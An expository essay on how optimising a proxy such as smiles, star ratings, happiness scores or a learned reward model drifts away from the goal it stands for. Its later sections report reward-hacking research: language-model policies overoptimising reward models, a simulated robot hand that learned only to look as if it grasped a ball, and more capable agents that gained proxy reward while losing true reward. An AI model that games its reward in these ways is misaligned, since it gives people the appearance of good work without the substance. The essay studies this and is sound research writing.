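The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The preamble gives scientific reasons first: expressions vary between cultures, between situations and within one person, and emotion-reading systems have limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues had already listed the same three shortcomings in almost the same words.

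The preamble also warns that such systems can discriminate and intrude, and that employers and schools have power over the people they watch. Better detectors would weaken the scientific reasons but not the concern about power. An accurate mood reader might well be worse than an inaccurate one for an employee who wants to keep a bad mood private.

Under the Act's preamble, detecting an obvious expression such as a smile counts as emotion recognition only if somebody uses it to infer an emotion. An employer who counts smiles without drawing conclusions about anyone's mood therefore seems to fall outside this ban, although other laws may apply. But counting smiles can still make them a much less reliable sign of how employees feel.

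### A thousand moments in a shop

Suppose that a camera records a shop's staff at 1,000 separate moments, and that its detector never makes a mistake about a smile. The staff are happy in 300 of these moments. They smile in 80% of the happy moments and in 10% of the others. (These rates are invented for the example, and they are kinder to smiles than much of the research.)

The camera then records 0.8 × 300 = 240 smiles in happy moments and 0.1 × 700 = 70 in the rest, which makes 310 altogether. The probability that a smile marks a happy moment is

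P(happy | smile) = 240 / 310 ≈ 77%.

Without seeing a person's face, an observer would put the chance that the person is happy at a given moment at 30%. Seeing a smile raises that chance to 77%, because people are eight times as likely to smile when they are happy as when they are not.

Now the manager orders staff to smile, and they comply in 95% of all moments, happy or not. The camera records 0.95 × 300 = 285 smiles in happy moments and 0.95 × 700 = 665 in the rest, or 950 altogether. The same calculation gives

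P(happy | smile) = 285 / 950 = 30%.

This equals the base rate, the share of all moments that are happy. A smile is now equally likely in every kind of moment, so seeing one gives no reason to revise the estimate. Neither does a missing smile, since 15 of the 50 moments without one are happy, which is also 30%. The number of smiles has tripled without making anyone happier, and the manager can no longer use smiles to tell whether people are happy.

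The rule might affect how the staff feel. Experiments suggest that putting on a smile improves people's mood slightly on average, though having to do it for a whole shift could easily have the opposite effect. If the rule added 30 happy moments along with the 640 extra smiles, only 33% of smiles would occur in happy moments.

### Predicting a state and acting on its sign

The shop example separates two calculations that both involve smiles. Let S be the state that people want and I the indicator. A detector uses P(S | I), the probability of the state given the indicator, as measured while the indicator has its ordinary causes. A maximiser has to choose an action, and it picks

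the action *a* with the highest E[I | do(*a*)],

where E stands for the expected value. The notation do(*a*) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, and it means that somebody brings *a* about, as opposed to noticing that *a* has happened. The designer would prefer the action with the highest E[S | do(*a*)]. Nothing in P(S | I) guarantees that these are the same action, because P(S | I) was measured before anybody did *a*.

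Suppose the manager instead shortened the shifts, and this raised the number of happy moments from 300 to 500 without changing why people smile. The staff would then smile in 400 of the happy moments and 50 of the others.

| Action | Happy moments | Smiles | Chance that a smile marks happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 300 | 310 | 77% |
| Order staff to smile | 300 | 950 | 30% |
| Shorten shifts | 500 | 450 | 89% |

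A system that maximises smiles gives the order because it raises the count from 450 smiles to 950, even though there are 200 fewer happy moments. With the same camera and the same count, a system that could only change shift lengths would make the staff happier. A study of how well smiles tracked happiness in the shop before the system changed anything would cover only the top row of the table.

The manager could discover the problem by asking staff in confidence how they feel and comparing their answers with the camera's count. The manager would have to do this after the change, because a check beforehand would have given the reassuring 77%. The answers would also have to stay out of the manager's targets, or staff would soon have a reason to adjust their answers as well.

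### Pictures that maximise a classifier

The same gap appears in image classifiers, where no people are involved. A classifier takes an image and gives a score for each label, such as "lion" or "smile". To maximise one score, a program can start from random dots, calculate how slightly lightening or darkening each pixel would change the score, and alter all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it. After many repetitions, the score is very high.

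Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran searches of this kind and others that worked by random mutation. They obtained images that looked to people like static or abstract patterns, but that leading classifiers labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. The classifiers were accurate on photographs because the pixel patterns they had learned to use nearly always come from a real object there. A search can produce those patterns without the object, just as staff ordered to smile can do so without being happy.

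Engineers can make the classifier harder to fool by training it on altered images with the correct labels. Progress has been slow even in simple cases. On a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories, ordinary classifiers get almost every picture right. When an attacker can change each pixel slightly, the record accuracy is about 74%, set by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with larger models and more data. They estimated that people would do about as well, because some of the altered pictures no longer match their labels.

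In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando and colleagues still described progress on such small changes as slow, and thought the corresponding problems for language models were harder. The errors that Manokara and colleagues reported for FaceReader in 2026 are more ordinary, since nobody was trying to fool the program.

Training a classifier to be robust does help. When a program maximises the score of such a classifier, the result often looks to people like the thing on the label, as Hibbard would have expected. But the program can draw a perfectly convincing smiling face without anyone being happy.

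### A drawing program that learned from faces

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) trained a drawing program on smiles, and its drawings improved. The team came from the MIT Media Lab and Google's AI research group, Google Brain, and included Rosalind Picard, who had studied the frustrated smiles. Their ambition was much larger than this experiment. Much like Hibbard, they wanted AI systems to seek signs that people are pleased, and they suggested that a system motivated by the satisfaction people express would be less likely to act against human interests.

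It used Sketch RNN, a program that had learned to draw from a large collection of quick human sketches. Sketch RNN turns a list of 128 numbers into a series of pen strokes. Different lists produce different drawings of the same thing, such as a cat, and a random list usually gives something recognisable. The researchers trained a second program to choose better lists, without changing Sketch RNN itself.

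They first checked which facial expressions went with liking a sketch. In a pilot, seven people rated the quality of 30 sketches while a webcam recorded their faces. Ratings rose with the expression detector's scores for contentment (a correlation of 0.58) and amusement (0.55), and fell with its scores for concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41). This gave the researchers some evidence for their proxy objective before they optimised it, although seven people is a very small group.

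The training then went as follows:

1. 28 people looked at a total of 334 sketches, and the detector measured their expressions. The researchers compared each score with the person's own average, since some people look more cheerful at rest than others.
2. A network learned to predict these reactions from the 128 numbers behind each sketch. It had only 63 to 69 examples for each kind of drawing.
3. Another network learned to modify a random list of numbers so that the predicted reaction improved, with more amusement and contentment and less concentration and sadness. It also controlled how far to move from the original list.

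The researchers tested the result on people using their own webcams at home. The two versions' sketches appeared in random order, and neither the viewers nor the experimenters knew which was which. With 76 people and 536 sketches, the new version produced more amusement (t(535) = 2.31) and less sadness (t(535) = −2.01). Both results only just pass the usual threshold of about 2 for a t value, which is a difference divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. Contentment and concentration moved in the intended directions, but not by enough to rule out chance.

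Better evidence came from a separate test in which 79 people saw pairs of sketches and chose the one they preferred. They chose the new version 2,843 times (62%) and the original 1,770 times (38%). The significance test treats these choices as independent, although each person made dozens of them, so it somewhat overstates the certainty. The preference is still fairly large.

The drawings changed in sensible ways. The original program's rhinoceroses often didn't look like any particular animal, and the new ones were more realistic. The cats got larger, smiling faces with whiskers. It is hard to say whether the smiling cats are better drawings of cats or just better at making people smile back. This hardly matters for a program meant to please people with sketches, but it would matter to someone who wanted an accurate picture of a cat.

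### Why smiles were good enough

The reactions were noisy evidence of whether people liked the sketches. Jaques and colleagues noticed that people smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings and at their own faces in the on-screen webcam image. One person smiled broadly at a drawing no better than a scribble. The more sketches people had seen, the sadder they looked (a correlation of 0.25) and the less they seemed to concentrate (−0.16), so the same sketch could score differently at the start and end of a session.

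None of this ruined the experiment, because the program could not exploit it. The program could change only the 128 numbers, which controlled only the pen strokes. Someone who smiled at their own face added noise to the data, but drawing a different cat would not make that face appear more often. A system with more control could have raised the smile score without improving the drawings. It might have learned to enlarge the webcam image if it controlled the web page, or it could have shown selected sketches early, before viewers became less cheerful, if it controlled the order of the session.

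The optimisation pressure was also light. The researchers collected one batch of reactions, trained on it and stopped, and Sketch RNN kept the results close to drawings that people might make. The program maximised a predicted reaction, and the prediction was based on fewer than 70 examples for each kind of drawing. A harder search could have found lists of numbers for which the prediction was badly wrong. The experiment did not vary the pressure, so it does not show how much would have been too much.

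The preference test made the success credible because it did not use smiles. Since the program was trained on facial expressions, better expressions alone could not have shown whether the drawings had improved or the program had only become better at getting smiles. But preferring one sketch to another is weak evidence of happiness. The result also gives only slight support to the group's larger hope that such signals would keep a capable system from acting against people's interests, because such a system would have many more ways to get a smile.

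### From smiles to typed laughter

Jaques, Picard and other colleagues later applied the idea to chatbots. A typed conversation has no face to watch, so they looked for signs of pleasure in what users wrote. In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), they rewarded a chatbot for replies that led users to write more positively, as judged by a sentiment model, or to laugh, which a program can detect by counting each "ha". They combined these with other signals, such as how closely the chatbot's language resembled the user's.

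A chatbot has much more freedom than the sketching program, since it can choose from thousands of words at every step. The researchers therefore trained it on stored conversations instead of letting it experiment on people, and made the training method estimate rewards conservatively for replies with little evidence. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot's word choices moved away from those of a model trained on ordinary conversation. Without such a penalty, a system can earn reward with language that no person would use. Sketch RNN had placed a similar limit on the drawings by turning every list of numbers into something like a human sketch.

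As in the drawing experiment, the researchers collected separate ratings from people, in this case eighty users who talked to the chatbots. The new method scored significantly higher than earlier ways of training on stored conversations. The ratings mattered because people type "haha" for many reasons, including to be polite to a chatbot that has just said something odd.

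## Satisfaction ratings when people's pay or standing depends on them

In both of their experiments, Jaques and colleagues checked signs of pleasure against people's own judgements. Asking people seems better than reading their faces, since it requires no inference from an expression and people can mention things that never show in one. Nobody in those experiments stood to gain or lose by the answers, but companies, universities and governments use satisfaction scores to decide who gets work, students or money, and the people giving the scores often know this.

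### Five stars in an online labour market

In *Reputation Inflation* (2020), Filippas, Horton and Golden studied an online market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. At the end of a contract, the employer rated the worker from 1 to 5 stars on six aspects of the job, and the platform showed the worker's average on their profile. Between the start of 2007 and May 2016, the average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%.

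Employers may have become more satisfied because the workers had improved or the platform had got better at matching them with employers. Employers may also have been giving higher ratings for the same level of satisfaction, which Filippas and colleagues call reputation inflation. To separate the two explanations, the researchers needed a second measure of satisfaction that employers were under less pressure to inflate.

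For a time, the platform also asked employers privately whether they would hire the worker again, and told them it would not show the answers to workers or other employers. About 15% said "probably not" or "definitely not", although fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who said "definitely not", 28.4% still gave four stars or more in public. Almost nobody praised a worker in private and gave a bad rating in public. From June 2014, the platform asked for a private score from 0 to 10 instead. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell while public ratings of the same contracts rose slightly, so better work can't easily explain the rise in public ratings.

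Written comments provided a longer record. The researchers trained a program on early reviews to predict the star rating from the text, and then applied it to later ones. Between 2006 and 2016 the actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the prediction reached only 4.25. The share of the increase due to inflation is then

(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) ≈ 68%.

This is probably an underestimate, because written praise can inflate too. The share also depends on the method. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put it at 35–45% or more, while the abstract of the 2022 published version attributes "much of" the increase to inflation without giving a figure. A simpler comparison, which needs no trained program, is that employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

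Filippas and colleagues explain the inflation by the cost of giving a bad rating. In their model, a disappointed employer gives a good rating anyway if

b ≤ c × Δw,

where b is the benefit the employer gets from being honest, Δw is the pay that the worker loses after a bad rating, and c is the share of that loss that comes back to the employer, as guilt or as trouble with the worker. With their illustrative values, a bad rating costs the worker 0.36 of the value of a successful job if every employer is honest. If hardly any are, it still costs 0.18, so employers have a reason to be lenient even when good ratings mean very little. On a five-star scale, leniency also changes what counts as bad, because four stars can hurt a worker once nearly everyone else has five.

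A platform can make it harder for customers to rate honestly. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* describes a plan to make Uber riders explain any rating below five stars.

In March 2015 the labour platform began to publish each worker's average private score, which provided a test of the model. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so that workers could not tell who had given which. Private scores started rising immediately, while the sentiment of the written comments hardly changed. The effect on scores averaged only about 0.13 points on the ten-point scale, but it grew over time. Since employers had little reason to fear retaliation, Filippas and colleagues conclude that many didn't want to harm the worker. They acknowledge that workers may also have begun telling employers how much the scores mattered.

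The private score had been the evidence that public ratings were inflated. Once the private score could affect who got hired, it began to inflate too. This is why the shop manager in the earlier example had to keep confidential answers out of the targets.

Inflated ratings can still be useful. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type with more than 95% probability. If buyers give bad ratings rarely but honestly, a seller who collects several is probably bad. Ratings may therefore be good for comparing sellers at one time but poor for showing whether buyers are more satisfied than they were ten years ago. A platform that rewards its managers for the average rating needs to know whether satisfaction has changed.

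### Coached answers

In 2008 BBC News published a recording in which psychology lecturers at Kingston University in London urged students to inflate their answers to the National Student Survey, a satisfaction survey that newspapers use in ranking British universities. The lecturers warned that employers would think less of a degree from a department at the bottom of the rankings. England's higher-education funding council then removed the department from that year's results.

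The warning may well have been true. An unhappy student who answered honestly could have lowered the value of their own degree, so staff and students both gained from a false report of satisfaction. Someone who suspects a smile is false can ask the person how they feel, but there is no obvious way to check the answer if that is false too. People found out about the inflated marks only because somebody made a recording.

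### What a 7 out of 10 means

Governments ask people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole. The British version is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and people answer from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). National averages on such scales differ widely. *Average Happiness in 162 Nations 2010-2018*, from the World Database of Happiness, gives 7.7 for Austria and 3.7 for Benin.

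Satisfaction ratings contain information about people's lives. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) lists evidence that people who report being happier smile more in company, seem happier to their friends and families, and are less likely to kill themselves. But people's ratings also vary with their mood at the time.

Changes over time are harder to interpret. Suppose a woman answers 8, loses the use of her legs and answers 4, and two years later answers 7. She may really have recovered most of her satisfaction, which psychologists call adaptation. Or she may now use the scale differently, so that 7 means "as good as I can expect" where it used to mean something better. The same uncertainty affects the Easterlin paradox, the finding that average happiness has stayed roughly constant in many countries while incomes have risen a great deal. People may have got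 used to being richer, or they may have raised their standard for a 7. Filippas and colleagues could detect a change in standards because they could compare the stars with private scores and written comments, but there is no second measure of life satisfaction that everyone accepts.

The two explanations have different consequences for a government that wants a high average. If people adapt, a permanent improvement in their lives, such as the removal of a hardship they had got used to, raises the score only temporarily. If they change how they use the scale, the government could make lives better for decades without raising the average.

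### Whether averages can be compared

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, doubt that such surveys can show even which of two groups is happier on average. The answers rank people as "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", but they don't measure how far apart those levels are. Suppose everyone in one town is pretty happy, while in another half the people are very happy and half are not too happy. The second town is happier on average if the gap between "very happy" and "pretty happy" is larger than the gap between "pretty happy" and "not too happy", and less happy if it is smaller.

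Researchers usually get around this by assuming that happiness follows a normal distribution. If, under this assumption, group A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and group B has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.44, then A is happier on average. Replacing each person's happiness h with e^h keeps everyone in the same order, so it fits the same survey answers equally well. But the mean is now e^(1 + 0.5) ≈ 4.48 for A and e^(0.8 + 0.72) ≈ 4.57 for B, so B is happier on average. As Bond and Lang (2014) explained for the World Economic Forum, an exponential transformation that reverses the ranking always exists unless the two variances are exactly equal.

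In the 2014 version of *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang showed that the Easterlin paradox can appear or disappear depending on whether happiness is assumed to be normally or log-normally distributed. The same is true of the finding that men have become happier relative to women. In their 2019 paper, they tested nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that none met the conditions for ranking groups without such an assumption.

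One reply is to compare medians. Stretching the scale unevenly changes an average but not who is in the middle, so Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2022) argued that rankings of median happiness avoid the problem. Another reply, made by Kaiser and Vendrik, is that many reversals require people to use the scale in ways that few would. In the example above, going from 1 to 2 has to count for 2.7 times as much as going from 0 to 1, and going from 2 to 3 for 2.7 times as much again. Veenhoven's *Cross-National Differences in Happiness* (2012) had already examined a separate concern, that cultures answer such questions differently, and concluded that comparisons between nations are meaningful.

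These replies are fairly convincing for a difference as large as the one between Austria and Benin, but less so for the small changes that most policies produce. Medians would also make an odd target, because a government could relieve the misery of the unhappiest tenth of its population without changing the median.

### Happiness as the goal of policy

Frey and Stutzer think that governments should not maximise a happiness index, although they support measuring happiness. They say that happiness research has made them euphoric, and they signed a call for national indicators of well-being. They also see why people would want to maximise such an index. Unlike national income, it includes social relations and autonomy, and it gives every person equal weight.

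Frey and Gallus (2013) argue in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* that nobody can trust a national happiness index once it becomes an official goal, because citizens have a reason to answer strategically and the government has a reason to manipulate the result. A voter who wants more money for hospitals could report being less happy than they are. A government can influence even honest answers through the order and wording of the questions.

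A minister might gain a lot from a better national average, but few respondents would gain much by distorting their answers, because one answer barely changes the average. *Happiness and Public Policies* (2022) also treats manipulation by government as more important than manipulation by respondents. This argument is based on incentives, not on the record of countries that have tried it, but the labour market and Kingston examples show that similar pressures do change people's answers.

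Another part of the case would hold even if every answer were honest, because people care about how a government reaches its decisions as well as about the results. Stutzer calls this procedural utility. He would use well-being research to diagnose social problems and compare institutions, then leave the choice to democratic politics. *Political Economy of Happiness* (2022) adds that citizens can benefit from such research only if parties compete.

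The British government uses life satisfaction in a more limited way, to compare the costs and benefits of a project before funding it. Treasury guidance from 2021 defines a WELLBY as a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction for one year and values it at about £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a scheme to reduce loneliness raises the satisfaction of 500 people by 0.2 points for a year, it produces 500 × 0.2 = 100 WELLBYs, worth about £1.3 million.

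The case for using WELLBYs in appraisals is that loneliness and noise have no market price, so an appraisal that leaves them out in effect values them at zero. This use also puts less pressure on the survey answers than a national target would, because respondents usually have no stake in the project and the estimate is one consideration among several. But the calculation treats a rise from 2 to 3 as equal to a rise from 7 to 8, and Bond and Lang say nobody can know whether the two are equal. If departments found that high WELLBY estimates won them funding, they would also have a reason to prefer the studies that produced them.

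### When people adopt the measure as their own

The employers who gave five stars to workers they would not rehire still knew their own opinion of those workers. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes people who lose track of the difference between a measure and what they value. On holiday in Europe, two friends of a relative of his turned down the opera because it would add too few steps to their Fitbit counts. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but followed the step count because it was clearer than anything else they cared about.

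Nguyen defines *value capture* as what occurs when someone has rich or still-forming values, their surroundings offer a simplified version, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning without their adapting it to themselves. It can be voluntary, and it doesn't require a reward. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. Its makers warned loudly that it oversimplified when they published it, but governments became intensely concerned with their rank even though no money or other concrete benefit depended on it.

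His main case is the *US News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Law schools had pursued different missions, such as academic research or service to poor communities. Once the rankings appeared, a school that kept to an unusual mission fell in them and lost donations and applicants as a result. Administrators could try to raise their school's rank while privately thinking the ranking foolish. But many prospective students seemed to care about the ranking itself, and took "the best school" to mean the highest-ranked one, without first working out what they wanted from a legal education.

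Nguyen does not object to using a proxy as long as people keep checking it against what they want. Someone who wants to feel fitter can aim at a step count for a few months, ask whether they feel better, and drop the target if they don't. In value capture, the person stops checking or judges success only by the metric itself. A researcher may still say that they value understanding, but judge every article by its citations. A satisfaction survey would probably miss this, because a researcher whose citations are rising will sincerely report that things are going well.

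Nguyen thinks the trouble is that institutions need metrics they can apply to everybody in the same way, and such metrics leave out whatever is subtle or particular to one person. Nguyen doesn't object to the values coming from outside, since most values do. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, Neth agrees that something goes wrong but doubts that this omission fully explains it, because every proxy leaves things out and people still make better decisions with some proxies than without any. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy makes things worse.

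His answer uses a model from the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which resources are limited and the proxy ignores some of the things that matter. Suppose the value of a situation is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and resources impose the limit 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best outcome is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who can measure only happiness will keep moving resources into it until beauty is at its minimum of 0 and happiness is about 4.25. This lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 if they began with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if they began with 2 of each, in which case maximising the proxy was better than doing nothing.

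Neth generalises this into a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds when at least one thing the proxy ignores is now above its minimum and, if it fell to that minimum, things would be worse than they are now, whatever else improved. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. Neth thinks the condition often holds, because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. The result does not establish how soon the decline begins.

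Neth says this vindicates Nguyen's worry, and it explains why a law school that cares only about its rank may end up a worse law school. But his model holds the true values fixed while pursuing the proxy changes the world, and in value capture the values change too. If the couple on holiday now care more about steps than about opera, they lost nothing by their present values. We can say the holiday went badly only if we decide that their earlier values still count.

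## A simulated human judge: how the gap grows with optimisation

Neth's result leaves open how soon the decline begins. Researchers can find the turning point in a real system by optimising a proxy objective harder and harder while checking the outcome with people, but this takes a great many human judgements. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided collecting them by using a computer model in place of the people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports their measurements of how the gap between a proxy and its target grows with optimisation pressure.

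### How a reward model learns

A reward model starts out as a language model. Engineers alter it so that it outputs a single number, its score for an answer, instead of more text. They then show people a prompt with two answers and record which answer each person prefers. The usual way to connect scores with preferences is the Bradley–Terry model. If the two answers score a and b, then

P(the person prefers the answer that scored a) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

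Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the choices people made become more probable under this formula. Only the difference between two scores matters, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

People's choices are the indicator here, and the score is the proxy objective. Researchers call the chatbot they are optimising the *policy*, and they commonly optimise it in one of two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training program adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

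In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from answers it has just written. As training changes those answers, they become less like the ones that people compared, and the scores become less trustworthy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this complication at the centre of its account.

### A model in place of the people

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their "gold" judge and defined the true quality of an answer as its score from this model. OpenAI had built the model for InstructGPT, a language model that follows written instructions. The experiment had three stages:

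1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked whichever answer it scored higher as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept 10% for testing.
2. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from these comparisons. They saw which answer the gold model preferred but not its scores. These were the proxies.
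3. The researchers optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning. They recorded the gold scores along the way, but these had no influence on the policy.

Gold scores were easy to obtain, so the researchers could check the true quality at every level of optimisation pressure. True quality rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

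### How far a policy has moved

To plot these curves, the researchers measured optimisation pressure using the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the original policy and the optimised one. For each answer sampled from the optimised policy, we can calculate how many times more likely that policy is to write it than the original was. The average natural logarithm of this ratio over many answers estimates the KL divergence. It is 0 if nothing has changed and about 2.3 if every sampled answer has become ten times as likely, since ln 10 ≈ 2.3. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so the researchers used its square root, d, to measure how far the policy had moved.

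For best-of-n sampling there is an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from how much likelier selection makes each answer. Let u be the share of the original policy's answers that score below a particular answer. That answer wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and it could be any of the n answers drawn. Selection therefore makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely. The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among winning answers, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the ratio averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

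With 10 answers, d is about 1.2. It rises to 2.4 with 1,000 answers and only 3.2 with 60,000, so best-of-n sampling moves a policy very slowly. Reinforcement learning can move it much further because each training step starts where the last one ended. If nothing limits this movement, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

### The shape of the decline

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

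best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The gold score starts at 0 because the researchers set the original policy's average to 0. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

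Under best-of-n sampling, the formula for the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Returning to 0 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the score returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance, which may only require more training.

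The researchers chose both formulas by trying several, so a good fit to the same data would not prove much. They therefore tested whether the best-of-n formula, which they had chosen after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, could predict results for up to 60,000, and it did. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score itself.

The distance d cannot be used to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain or loss. This is partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither score. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

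### Larger models and more comparisons

A larger proxy gave better results. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same α could be used for every size, with only β falling as the proxy grew. This suggests that a larger proxy does little for the early gains but delays the decline.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference.

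A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. The researchers had thought a more capable policy might exploit the proxy sooner. The larger policy did start from a higher gold score and gain less. The similarity is only mildly reassuring, because the comparison covered just two sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) discusses it alongside experiments in which more capable agents often obtained a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than weaker ones.

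Engineers can also pause optimisation periodically to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. If α and β stay the same in each round, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts that splitting a distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. Gao and colleagues calculated this but did not test it experimentally. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes the benefit of repeated retraining as real but diminishing.

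### What a simulated judge cannot show

The gold model is also a reward model, so people may disagree with it. The experiment measured the gap between a proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. People who compare answers sometimes choose one that only appears to do what they asked. In an earlier experiment with human judges, a simulated robot hand learned to look as though it was grasping a ball. If a gold model made the same mistake as those judges, its score would keep rising even though the hand was not grasping the ball.

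The proxies and the gold model also had the same basic design, so they may have made some of the same mistakes. In that case, the proxies' scores would have matched the gold model's for longer than they would have matched people's judgements, and over-optimisation would look milder than it is.

A gold model also gives an answer the same score however many flattering answers it has already scored, whereas a person's standards can shift over weeks of conversation. The experiment therefore leaves out how trying to satisfy people can change what satisfies them. The decline in the gold score shows that over-optimisation can occur even without this effect, when the judge is perfectly consistent.

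### What later experiments changed

Some newer training methods adjust the policy directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too. This makes sense, because the policy still learns from a limited set of comparisons, which are a proxy for what people want.

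*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. It also concludes that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make generative reward models, which write out their judgement in words, harder to exploit.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows, the achievable gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

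√(the smaller of log M and K).

While K is below log M, the gain grows with √K, which is d, so the rule agrees with the early part of the earlier curves. Once K passes log M, the comparisons contain too little information for any further gain, and more pressure only risks over-optimisation. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

The limit is proportional to the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so it grows slowly. Raising M from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raises the limit by only about 22%. Aouad and colleagues also proved that no way of using the comparisons could beat a limit of this form. The proof assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed. The judge in their experiments was again a model.

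### One exploit in a thousand

A proxy can be almost perfect and still fail badly under selection. In a small example, the true quality of a policy's answers is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy score equals the true quality, except that 1 answer in 1,000 is an exploit, with a proxy score of 10 and a true quality of −3.

In an ordinary test, this proxy looks excellent. Given two random answers, it picks the better one about 99.8% of the time, and its correlation with true quality is 0.92. Now let the policy write n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The expected quality takes three steps to work out:

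1. The chance that none of the n answers is an exploit is 0.999^n. For 1,000 answers this is 0.368.
2. If there is no exploit, the proxy picks the answer that really is best. The expected quality of the best of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 ordinary answers is about 1.54, 2.51, 3.24 and 3.85.
3. If there is an exploit, it wins, because an ordinary answer practically never scores 10. The quality is then −3.

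For 1,000 answers, the expected quality is 0.368 × 3.24 + 0.632 × (−3) ≈ −0.7, and the expected proxy score is 0.368 × 3.24 + 0.632 × 10 ≈ 7.5.

The table compares this with a proxy whose errors are much larger but normally distributed. Its score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same variance as the quality. It picks the better of two random answers only 75% of the time, and its correlation with quality is 0.71.

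| Answers per prompt | Exploitable proxy: score | Exploitable proxy: true quality | Noisy proxy: score | Noisy proxy: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | −0.7 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −3.0 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

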